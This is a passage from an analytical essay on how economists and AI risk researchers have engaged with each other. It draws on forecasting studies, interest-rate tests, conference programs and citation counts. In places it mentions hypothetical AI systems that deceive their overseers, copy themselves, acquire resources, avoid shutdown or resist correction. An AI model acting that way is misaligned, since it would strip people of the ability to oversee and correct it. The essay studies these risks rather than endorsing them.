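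Risk researchers also had a good reason not to wait for data. Extinction would leave nobody to analyze it, and if Bostrom was right about the treacherous turn, a long record of good behavior would prove little. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists likewise had no data on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, so they did the calculation and concluded that it would not. But their calculation relied on physics that experiments had confirmed many times. Nobody has a comparably well-tested theory of what a superintelligent machine would do, so an argument about one can go wrong at any step without anyone noticing.

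### Cowen's demand for a model

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, directly challenged risk researchers to meet the economists' standard when he discussed AI on the podcast EconTalk in May 2023. The episode description, which Cowen (2023) shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, says that worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom to reduce an uncertain risk. He said he had asked well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how the world would end. He pointed out that COVID and climate change have many models, which people can dislike and test against data. But after some 20 years of serious discussion of AI, he said, "there isn't a single model done". The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* transcribes his remarks and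 links to a prediction market on whether he would acknowledge such a model by October.

Cowen's claim was wrong if taken literally, because models did exist. One commenter replied by citing Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 model, which multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. Economists had produced models too. Gans's paperclip paper, for example, shows mathematically when a machine would take people's resources, although its conclusion is reassuring.

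Another commenter thought a model would be worse than nothing, because nobody knows what preferences an AGI would have, and called modeling at this stage a "pretense of knowledge". Suppose that, in a model like Carlsmith's, catastrophe requires six steps. If each is 80 percent likely, the chance of catastrophe is 26 percent. If each is 60 percent likely, it is 5 percent. Few people could say with confidence which estimate is closer to the truth, so the calculation doesn't settle much. A third reader built a small model in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly worse once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The reader sent it to Cowen and reported that Cowen agreed it was "cool, but not actual evidence".

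Cowen was asking the risk researchers to state their assumptions precisely and to check their models against data. The first request was fair, and they could meet it. Economists have since helped, with Jones's models of acceptable risk and Growiec and Prettner's four separate events. But they could not meet the second request, because there is no record of AI takeovers to check a model against, whereas climate modelers have a century of temperatures. Researchers can at most test parts of a model, for instance by measuring whether deception improves faster than oversight in existing systems.

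Cowen also stressed how little anyone could predict about AI. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that people often move from "we have literally no idea how it could go" to "it'll be fine", and that the second doesn't follow from the first. He is right, but complete uncertainty doesn't support a confident prediction of disaster either.

### What interest rates could reveal

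People who expect an event often act before it happens, and their actions affect prices. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes watching the long-term real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 20 years has little reason to save now, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. If enough people hold either belief, they save less and try to borrow more, which pushes the interest rate up.

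Economists often express this with a formula called the Ramsey rule, here with an added term for the risk of death:

r = ρ + m + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is people's impatience, m is the yearly chance of death, g is the growth of consumption, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose impatience is 1 percent, growth is 2 percent, γ is 1 and the chance of death is zero. The interest rate is then 3 percent. If people expect growth of 30 percent a year instead, which is the threshold Chow and colleagues use for aligned transformative AI, the interest rate rises to 31 percent. If they expect growth to stay at 2 percent but see a 5 percent chance of extinction every year, it rises to 8 percent.

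In an essay at the start of 2023, Chow and two colleagues argued that real interest rates were too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI within the next few decades. They later tested the link between real rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, since the yields on these bonds are already real rates. Higher rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. They acknowledged that this was only a correlation and that the observations were not independent, so they also examined how rates responded when forecasters changed their growth expectations and when news about patents gave people reason to expect more growth. A larger set of forecasts, covering 89 countries over 30 years, gave similar results. For the link between real rates and extinction risk, they relied on earlier research about mortality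 and saving.

The test has several weaknesses. We could not tell from a rise in interest rates whether investors expected rapid growth or extinction. Share prices don't help much. They would fall if investors expected extinction, but they could move either way if investors expected rapid growth, because higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. The test also assumes that markets reflect what well-informed people believe. A trader who expects extinction in 2040 can borrow and spend now, but can profit from the prediction only if other traders come to share it before then. And people who expect to lose their wages to AI may save more, which would push rates down.

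The test is also much better at detecting a high probability than a low one. Suppose money would be almost worthless to people after either event, because they would be very rich or dead. If investors saw a 50 percent chance of one of these events within ten years, the ten-year rate would rise by about seven percentage points, which would be obvious. If they saw a 10 percent chance within 30 years, the thirty-year rate would rise by only about a third of a point, which ordinary movements could easily hide. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but poor evidence about the modest chance of catastrophe that already worries many risk researchers.

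### Eight weeks of argument

Another approach is to ask people who disagree to explain their views to each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, mostly in world politics. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

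For eight weeks the participants read, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25 percent, and the skeptics' was 0.10 percent. At the end, the estimates were 20 and 0.12 percent. Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

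The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The participants looked for questions that could be answered before 2030 and would bring them closer together. The best one they found was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair, the answer would be expected to reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. Most of that reduction would come from the case where no such ability was found, which would reassure the concerned participant.

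The groups wanted different kinds of evidence. If experts agreed by 2030 on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25 to 2 percent, while the median skeptic would not change theirs. Skeptics distrusted arguments with many steps and wanted demonstrations of dangerous behavior. Both groups reasoned from history, but they chose different precedents, and data cannot settle which one AI resembles more. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and concerned participants from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

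The study's twenty-two participants were chosen because they disagreed, so we can't infer how common either view is, and the study was not designed to examine economists. Field's larger survey found a similar split among AI experts, whose beliefs fell into two clusters. People in one cluster tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, that humans could always switch them off, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control. They knew more about safety research but slightly less about practical machine learning. Field suggests that better explanations of safety concepts would help, but the survey can't establish whether reading about safety makes people worry or the other way around. Three-quarters of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic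 risks, so many of those who thought the danger overstated still took it seriously.

### What economists expect from very capable AI

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the same institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took participants eight hours on average. They forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first based on their own expectations and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or even days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

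| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Yearly growth by 2050: expected | Yearly growth by 2050: rapid progress | Labor force participation in 2050: expected | Labor force participation in 2050: rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
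| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

In 2025 the economy was growing by 2.4 percent a year, and 62.6 percent of adults had a job or were looking for one. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. Even under that scenario, their median growth forecast was far below the 30 percent a year that some writers on transformative AI consider possible. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of wealth by 2050, up from 71 percent in 2023.

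The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarizes the reasons economists gave in writing, including the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, an aging population, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centers. These are sensible reasons to expect delay, but they explain growth in 2030 better than growth in 2050, when machines better than people at most tasks would have existed for 20 years. Economists were also very unsure. In the rapid scenario, the median economist saw a one-in-ten chance that growth around 2050 would be above 7 percent and the same chance that it would be below 1 percent.

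The forecasts have other limits. The organizers contacted 4,866 experts, and only about 3 percent completed the survey. Just two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known figures. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have kept the forecasts close to past trends.

### How capable AI becomes, or what follows

Cunningham (2025) compared published forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* and concluded that they differ mainly because they assume different AI, rather than different effects from the same AI. The most extreme forecasts support this. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Acemoglu expects AI to raise American productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years, while Korinek's scenarios reach growth of 18 percent a year. But Acemoglu was estimating the effect of AI that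 firms could realistically adopt soon, and Korinek was modeling an economy with AGI.

Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by asking everyone about the same three scenarios. They divided the total spread in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 into four parts:

| Source of the spread | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| How capable AI becomes | 4.9% | 0.3% |
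| How much growth follows | 78.7% | 16.1% |

Disagreement about what would follow from AI capabilities was about 50 times as large as disagreement about the capabilities themselves, although both were much smaller than economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. Cowen recommended the study in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* and highlighted a line that attributed 5.2 percent of the spread to disagreement about capabilities, but nearly all of that 5.2 percent comes from individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

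The ratio of 50 to one exaggerates the difference, because a dispute about capabilities affects a growth forecast only if people think capabilities affect growth. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent. If both think it would add one percentage point to growth, their forecasts differ by only 0.1 points. If both think it would raise growth from 2.5 to 30 percent, their forecasts differ by 2.75 points. The scenarios were also broad, so two people who both imagined rapid progress may have had different machines in mind. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this second problem but doubt that it accounts for much of the result.

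Other evidence suggests the same. In an earlier survey that Chow and colleagues cite, AI researchers expected human-level machines before 2050, while economists expected them after 2070. In the 2026 study, economists and AI experts gave almost the same chance of substantial progress by 2030 but still differed considerably on how much growth rapid progress would bring. Another panel, surveyed in February 2026, thought rapid progress was more likely but made much the same economic forecasts.

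The concerned and skeptical groups in the 2023 project differed by 20 points in their estimates of existential risk from AI. Disagreement about whether highly capable machines would arrive can explain little of that gap, because both groups put the chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 at about 90 percent. They disagreed about how fast machines would go on to surpass people in everything else, whether those machines would have dangerous goals, and whether society would respond in time. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. However, the groups gave fairly similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40 and 30 percent.

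On this evidence, people disagree more about what would follow from very capable AI than about whether it will arrive. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found a related pattern in *Why They Disagree*, which used language models to locate where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, 40 percent of the basic disagreements were about causes and 26 percent were about forecasts. On jobs, 38 percent were about causes and 48 percent were about forecasts. Few disagreements on either subject were about values or present facts. The podcast's guests are not a representative sample, but the result helps explain why new data rarely end the argument.

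Economists have begun to model AI's economic effects separately from the risk that people lose control of it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from a path for AI's capabilities and calculates the effects on growth, wages and unemployment by 2030. The model does not calculate the chance that people lose control, and the 2026 survey did not ask economists to estimate it. Some of them still mentioned existential risk in their written reasons, as something that might reduce GDP.

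## Who met whom: conference programs and government workshops

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project debated for eight weeks and barely changed their views. Economists and AI risk researchers had been attending some of the same meetings since 2015. The programs for those meetings list who spoke about jobs and who spoke about controlling AI, so they can show whether anyone spoke about both.

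In the counts below, people belong to the field they worked in at the time, whatever they had studied. An economist is anyone with a post in an economics department, business school or economic research institute. A risk researcher is anyone with a post at an organization devoted to AI risk. A person crossed over if the program lists them as a speaker or panelist in both an economics session and a control session.

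According to the attendee biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), Nate Soares had a degree in economics but worked at MIRI, so he counts as a risk researcher under the rule. Osborne, co-author of the 47 percent estimate, taught machine learning, so he counts as neither an economist nor a risk researcher. Hanson counts as both because he taught economics at George Mason University and was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute.

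| Event | Economics session | Control session | People who spoke in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, January 2015 | 7 people listed, 5 of them economists | 8 people listed, no economists | None |
| White House workshops, summer 2016 | New York: 100 experts, behind closed doors | Pittsburgh: 26 speakers, no economists | Unknown |
| Asilomar, January 2017 | At least 10 people, at least 2 of them economists | 15 people listed, no economists | None listed |
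| NBER, Toronto, September 2017 | 14 papers, nearly all by economists | No such session | None |

### Four days in Puerto Rico

The first of these meetings took place in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Brynjolfsson on the scientific organizing committee with Russell and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, the institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk supported the meeting. People worried about extinction therefore paid for a meeting where economists discussed jobs in front of leading AI researchers.

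On Saturday morning everyone heard one talk on each of the conference's themes, including Brynjolfsson on economics and Russell on the long-term future of intelligence. In the economics session that afternoon, McAfee, Manyika and Osborne spoke about how to gain the benefits of AI without harming workers, then joined a discussion with Brynjolfsson, Hanson, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto's business school and Scott Phoenix, who ran an AI company.

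The session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" came a day later. The speakers were Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman, and the panel included Yudkowsky, Vernor Vinge, Shane Legg of DeepMind and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London. None of them had been on the economics program. Strangely, the organizers put Hanson on the labor market panel, although he had argued with Yudkowsky about the intelligence explosion for years.

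The sessions ran one at a time, so the economists could have stayed to hear Bostrom, and Yudkowsky could have heard McAfee. The organizers also set aside two and a quarter hours after lunch on each of the two full days for "free play" and discussions on the beach. This gave participants four and a half hours in which they could talk, compared with three for the economics session. Outsiders can't know what they said to each other there, because the organizers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission.

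Only five of the more than 70 attendees in the biographies were economists by the rule above: Agrawal, Brynjolfsson, Hanson, Manyika and McAfee. The date may be part of the reason. The American Economic Association held its annual meeting, where departments also interviewed job candidates, in Boston that same weekend in early January 2015.

A program can also leave out important guests. Howie Lempel of GiveWell had no listed role at the Puerto Rico conference, but he was working on Open Philanthropy's investigation of global catastrophic risks. Later that year, Open Philanthropy published its survey of AI risk and added to Musk's research grants. The conference may have influenced those decisions, but the timing alone can't prove it.

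### Separate workshops at the White House

In May 2016 the White House announced four public workshops on AI. According to Inside Privacy (2016), the announcement mentioned both job losses and the difficulty of predicting and controlling AI. Officials then held separate workshops on the two problems, in different cities.

The workshop on safety and control took place in Pittsburgh on 28 June, the day after a technical meeting. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists 26 speakers over the two days. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute was the only one from an organization devoted to AI risk. The public sessions dealt with safety requirements, algorithms, mathematical models and safety engineering, so "control" mostly meant making systems reliable. But Dario Amodei, then at Google, also spoke. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with Amodei as first author, had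 appeared that month.

Nine days later, New York University hosted the workshop on social and economic effects, chaired by Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google. The AI Now Institute, which grew out of the event, records that 100 experts spent a day behind closed doors on inequality, labor, ethics and health care before an evening open to the public. NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016) explains that the organizers were interested in decisions that people would have to make within five to ten years. Almost everyone who thought about superintelligence expected it later than that. Furman gave his speech about too little AI at this workshop. The White House's National Economic Council co-hosted in New York but not in Pittsburgh.

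### What the White House concluded

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016) summarized the workshops and left the economic questions to "a separate White House working group". The council's technology committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

The committee agreed with the experts it had consulted that AGI was at least decades away, but its main argument did not depend on the date. It thought the government's near-term policies should be almost the same whether or not fears about AGI were justified. In its view, the best preparation was to deal with existing risks to security, privacy and safety, and to invest in research on more capable systems and how to manage them. This argument is reasonable about what to do first but less convincing about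 how much to do, because a government that believed the fears would presumably spend far more on research on how to control AGI.

The committee still wanted officials to watch for AGI. It recommended that a government subcommittee track milestones and report on them to senior officials, that the government monitor other countries' progress, and that companies share how close they were to a milestone. It also recommended prioritizing basic and long-term AI research.

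Researchers at the workshops had suggested possible milestones. One was a robot that could do all the routine cleaning in a household as well as a person. Another was a single method that did the work of several specialized ones. A third was a system that had learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Chatbots had passed the second and third by 2023, only seven years into the 20-year period in which the report's signatories thought AGI very unlikely. Neither milestone amounts to AGI, but the researchers had offered them as signs that it might be approaching.

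MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* called the White House report "very promising" and highlighted its recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities, even though the report gave superintelligence little weight. MIRI also reprinted some of the 161 public comments the White House had received, including several from skeptics. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI were based on a misunderstanding of the technology. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The main American association of AI researchers reported that most AI researchers were skeptical of superintelligence as Bostrom described it, though it also asked for money for AI safety engineering.

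Hibbard (2016), who had been in Puerto Rico, objected in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* to a passage in the report that compared AI's promise with that of mobile computing. He suspected that officials knew the comparison was too modest and had used it to avoid alarming the public.

The report on jobs, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), followed in December. Furman signed it with four other officials, two of whom, John Holdren and Megan Smith, had also signed the October report. Furman's council and the National Economic Council also had representatives on the subcommittee that wrote the October report. Inside the government, at least, some of the same people were responsible for both subjects.

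The officials nevertheless kept the subjects apart in writing. The December report proposes investing in AI, training people for new jobs, and helping workers who lose their old ones. It estimates that self-driving vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million existing American jobs. A box called "The End of Work?" discusses how society would distribute income if machines replaced most human labor, a scenario the officials called speculative. The report also mentions the need to ensure that AI "does not diverge from originally intended uses", which had been the subject of a workshop in Pittsburgh, but as an example of the supervisory jobs that AI might create.

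### The same division at Asilomar

Two years after its Puerto Rico conference, the Future of Life Institute held a larger one at Asilomar, California. Brynjolfsson again helped organize it, and the sponsors included Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Brynjolfsson and Russell among the speakers on the opening morning. After that, the program again covered jobs and control on separate afternoons.

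On Friday, McAfee and Sachs discussed the economy with Eric Schmidt of Google and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn. Several computer scientists discussed how AI was changing work, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman talked about what makes people happy. The 15 speakers and panelists in Saturday's session on superintelligence included Amodei, who had by then moved to OpenAI, and Soares. Nobody is listed in both sessions.

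Brynjolfsson's slides, *AI and the Economy* (2017), give some idea of what the audience learned from economists. They reviewed what had changed since Puerto Rico under the heading "From Lonely Voices to a Growing Chorus". Brynjolfsson included Sachs, who warned of long-term misery, and Acemoglu and Restrepo, who had estimated that each additional robot reduced employment by about seven workers. He also listed the two White House reports and a session on AI taking place "right now" at the American Economic Association's meeting in Chicago, which again overlapped with the conference.

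The slides contain nothing about loss of control, although Brynjolfsson may have discussed it aloud. The closest they come is "humans can revolt", the last in a list of reasons why people might not be replaced as horses were. Revolt helps workers only while people still have the power to change the rules, and the speakers in the superintelligence session did not assume that people would keep that power.

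Some people from the two sides met outside these two sessions. Crawford and Whittaker, who had chaired the New York workshop, both came to Asilomar, and Crawford joined a panel on law with Sam Altman of OpenAI. Dylan Hadfield-Menell also attended, a year before he and Gillian Hadfield applied the economics of contracts to alignment, but the program contains no evidence that the conference gave him the idea. Acemoglu is not on either conference's list of participants.

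### Economists invite the scientists to dinner

In September 2017 the economists held their own conference, which Agrawal and his colleagues Gans and Avi Goldfarb organized for the NBER in Toronto. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the conference volume, quotes their invitation to "30 leading economists" to plan the next 20 years of research on AI. The organizers asked their guests to imagine that economists had met in 1995 to prepare for the internet. They also mentioned that the White House had published several reports on AI's possible effects, while economists had done little research on it.

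The NBER program lists 14 papers over two days. On the first day, economists discussed innovation, productivity, market design, economic research itself, prediction, privacy and trade. Former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers joined a policy panel, and investor Vinod Khosla spoke at lunch. The second day covered behavior, income distribution, growth, economic history, competition and employment, ending with Autor's study of productivity and jobs in 19 countries. Nobody from an organization devoted to AI risk was on the program.

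Three AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, spoke on a panel at dinner on the first evening. According to Agrawal and colleagues, they explained what AI could do and what they expected it to do in future. Hinton did not become one of the best-known people warning about loss of control until 2023.

Superintelligence did come up in the economists' own papers. Aghion, Jones and Jones presented a paper on growth that aimed, according to its NBER abstract, to "engage the concepts of 'singularities' and 'superintelligence'" that computer scientists were discussing. Korinek and Stiglitz presented their work on machines that replace workers. The version they issued that year ends by discussing superhuman machines that people may be unable to own. Their discussant was Tyler Cowen, who complained six years later that nobody had modeled how AI would end the world.

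Agrawal and colleagues wrote that superintelligent machines were "not a focal aspect of any chapter" in the volume, though several chapters touched on their economic consequences. They were reassured by the idea that growth depends on whatever is hardest to improve, and concluded that "scarcity limits both growth and the downside risk". That may be true of economic losses, but Growiec and Prettner later saw the same kind of bottleneck as a reason to expect a takeover.

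The best evidence that contact changed an economist's mind comes from Patrick Francois of the University of British Columbia, who commented on the growth paper. He recalled that many discussions at the conference were about the possibility that there would be nothing people could do better than machines, and he admitted he "found the scientists' views compelling on this". But the scientists who persuaded him built AI rather than studying its risks, and the question was the future of human work, not whether people could control AI.

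### Whether Puerto Rico led to Toronto

Five people on the Toronto program had been to Puerto Rico or Asilomar: Agrawal, Brynjolfsson, Sachs, Kahneman and LeCun. Agrawal heard economists discuss AI at a conference about AI safety, then organized the economists' own conference less than three years later. The risk researchers may have helped bring that conference about by giving the economists an audience.

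However, no known account by Agrawal or the other organizers connects the two meetings, and Agrawal had other reasons to be interested. Hinton worked at the same university, where Agrawal had founded the Creative Destruction Lab, a program to help science-based companies grow. The lab was one of the conference's supporters.

Agrawal's later work shows little sign that the session on an intelligence explosion impressed him. In the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of AI* (2024), an interview recorded that May, he described AI as a fall in the cost of prediction, a description he liked partly because it reminds people that there is "no ghost in the machine". An AI risk researcher could answer that a machine can pursue a badly chosen aim without one.

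Brynjolfsson's later work offers a clearer link between the fields. At the NBER's second Toronto conference, in 2018, he presented a paper on machine learning and occupations with Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist who had spoken in Puerto Rico and Pittsburgh. The two had also led a National Academies study of technology and the workforce, so their collaboration did not depend on the Puerto Rico meeting. Their joint work was about jobs. Contact between economists and computer scientists grew in these years, but it did not bring the topic of loss of control into economics.

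### Washington and Bletchley on the same day

After ChatGPT appeared, politicians organized the meetings and divided the subject in much the same way. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, and three other senators held nine closed forums on AI between September and December 2023. Acemoglu, Korinek and Atkinson attended the one on the workforce, on 1 November. Russell, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended one in December on "risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios". Senators could compare what the two groups told them, but the groups did not meet. None of the economists at the workforce forum attended the December one, although Atkinson's think tank, ITIF, had someone at both.

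On the day of the workforce forum, the British government opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. One discussion on the first day was about loss of control. Another covered AI's effects on society, including elections, crime and inequality, but no discussion had employment as its main subject. Trade unions were among those who protested beforehand. The government published the names of the participating organizations rather than a list of speakers by session, so the count used for Puerto Rico isn't possible.

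Jobs came up anyway just after the summit ended, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, interviewed Musk in front of an audience. Musk predicted that a point would come when nobody needed to work. He had warned about superintelligence in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar, and he saw no difficulty in discussing superintelligence and jobs in the same conversation.

### Extinction on the economists' program

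In September 2025 Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek organized an NBER workshop on the economics of transformative AI, where economists finally discussed extinction at a meeting of their own. Gans reported that "quite a few people" there thought superintelligent AI might well kill everyone, and that those people were more likely than not to live in Silicon Valley. This was one participant's impression, and he did not say how many of them were economists.

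The discussion centered on a paper by Charles Jones about how much to spend on reducing the risk. Jones pointed out that Americans had given up about 4 percent of GDP to limit deaths from COVID. According to Gans, Jones argued for spending $100 billion, but also thought that the usual value of a life, about $10 million, would justify spending 5 percent of GDP. That is roughly 15 times as much, so the sum depends heavily on what the money is supposed to achieve.

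Judith Chevalier of Yale suggested a much lower value of life, about $750,000, based on what society spends to protect itself from asteroids. At that value, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $7,500 per person instead of $100,000. Spending on asteroid protection may be low because people give little thought to rare disasters, rather than because they place little value on their lives. The two economists disagreed about how much to pay for safety, but both accepted that it was worth paying for.

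Jones, Chevalier and Gans had all been on the Toronto program in 2017, when Jones presented a model of singularities that did not include extinction. Gans doubted the argument for extinction but thought the risk should be taken seriously. He expected people to do harm with AI before any machine did so on its own.

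## Who cited whom

Reference lists are better evidence that people read one another's work than attendance at the same conference is. Each entry is a work the writers thought worth mentioning, and the sentence citing it usually shows why.

Seven reference lists are a small sample. Economists wrote five of the papers: Autor (2015), Aghion and colleagues (2017), Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), Jones (2023), and Growiec and Prettner (2026). AI researchers wrote the other two, the 2015 research priorities by Russell and colleagues and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016).

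A reference on an economist's list crosses over if it deals with machines more intelligent than people or with existential risk, unless it is an economist's own model of such machines. A reference on an AI researcher's list crosses over if it comes from economics, including economists' statistical methods and writing on basic income.

| Paper | References | Crossing over | Share | Main use of the crossing references |
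|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autor, 2015 | 62 | 1 | 2% | A roboticist's book |
| Aghion and colleagues, 2017 | 59 | 6 | 10% | How fast machines could improve |
| Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017 | 73 | 8 | 11% | When superhuman machines might arrive and what they would pursue |
| Jones, 2023 | 29 | 9 | 31% | Where the fear of extinction comes from |
| Growiec and Prettner, 2026 | 96 | about 38 | 40% | Why alignment is hard |
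| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | 85 | 12 | 14% | Questions about jobs and income |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | 170 | 11 | 6% | Statistical methods |

The figure for Growiec and Prettner is approximate because several of their references are forecasts that could go either way.

### What economists took from writing on superintelligence

Autor cites several works of computer science, including three on how computers recognize objects, and thanks the participants in a lunch seminar for economists and members of MIT's computer science laboratory. He cites almost nothing from AI risk research. The exception is *Mind Children* (1988), in which the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that robots would surpass people. The book is also a standard source for the observation that some things a small child finds easy are very hard for a computer, which fits Autor's argument about tacit knowledge.

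Autor ends by quoting Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, who complained in 1966 that the "bogeyman of automation", by which he meant the fear for jobs, used up worry that people should save for real problems. In his 2021 column, Acemoglu made the same complaint about superintelligence.

Aghion and colleagues introduce the singularity through I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They then distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, growth keeps accelerating, but output is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite by a definite date. They say Vinge appears to predict Type II, while Kurzweil, who expects the singularity around 2045, appears to predict Type I. They cite Yudkowsky and the mathematician Ray Solomonoff for studying Type II mathematically. The sixth reference is a blog post that collects 17 definitions of the singularity.

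The economists also divide production into mental and physical tasks and model a machine that improves its own mental ability without limit. In this model, output explodes only if the economy can do without the physical tasks, which they think is implausible, or if the machine can also find ways to speed those tasks up indefinitely. All six references concern the definition or speed of a singularity. Yudkowsky's paper is the one that describes a machine that pursues only paperclips, but the economists cite it for its mathematics and don't mention the machine's aims.

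Korinek and Stiglitz provide the clearest case in the 2017 papers of an economic argument that depends on a claim from AI risk research. They cite a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro for the idea that systems with very different aims would all seek resources, which Bostrom called instrumental convergence. Their own argument about competition for land and energy needs something like this, because machines that did not seek resources would not bid against people for them. Some of their other references supply only dates or phrases. They cite Bostrom for a survey in which most AI experts gave a 90 percent chance of human-level AI within the century, and they borrow the historian Yuval Noah Harari's labels "the gods" and "the useless" for people who can and cannot afford to enhance themselves.

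Jones has a higher share but uses the references less. Eight of the nine appear in two sentences showing that serious people, including Bostrom, the astronomer Martin Rees and the judge Richard Posner, have worried about extinction. None of them supplies a number for the model. Three other references are growth or risk models published by Open Philanthropy or the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford center close to effective altruism. They show that by 2023 organizations on the risk side were producing economics that an established growth theorist would cite, though they don't count as crossings under the rule.

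### The research priorities of 2015

Russell and colleagues drafted the most balanced document in the sample, with help from people at the Puerto Rico conference. It accompanied an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed, and it consists mostly of questions. Its short-term half has three parts, on economics, on law and ethics, and on computer science.

The economics part covers when machines will take over various jobs, what will happen to wages, which markets AI could disrupt, which policies would help, and whether GDP per person would still be a good guide to how well people live. It contains most of the 12 crossing references. It cites Frey and Osborne on the timing of automation, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee on the growth of total wealth and on ways to support people without enough work. It also cites two papers from the *Economic Journal* to support the point that unemployment,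 unlike leisure, often brings unhappiness and isolation. The document gives aristocrats in antiquity and many present-day citizens of Qatar as examples of people who have not needed to work, and raises the question of what allows such groups to flourish.

The computer science part divides the problem of reliable AI into four areas. Verification is about whether engineers built the system correctly, and validity is about whether they built the right system. Security is about deliberate manipulation by outsiders, and control is about whether people can still correct the system once it is running.

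The long-term half takes up the same four problems for machines that surpass people at most mental tasks. Because such machines might resist being switched off, it calls for research on "corrigible" systems, which would accept correction. Russell and colleagues thought a modest investment was justified even if researchers were unlikely to succeed in building such machines, just as people insure a house that will probably never burn down. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

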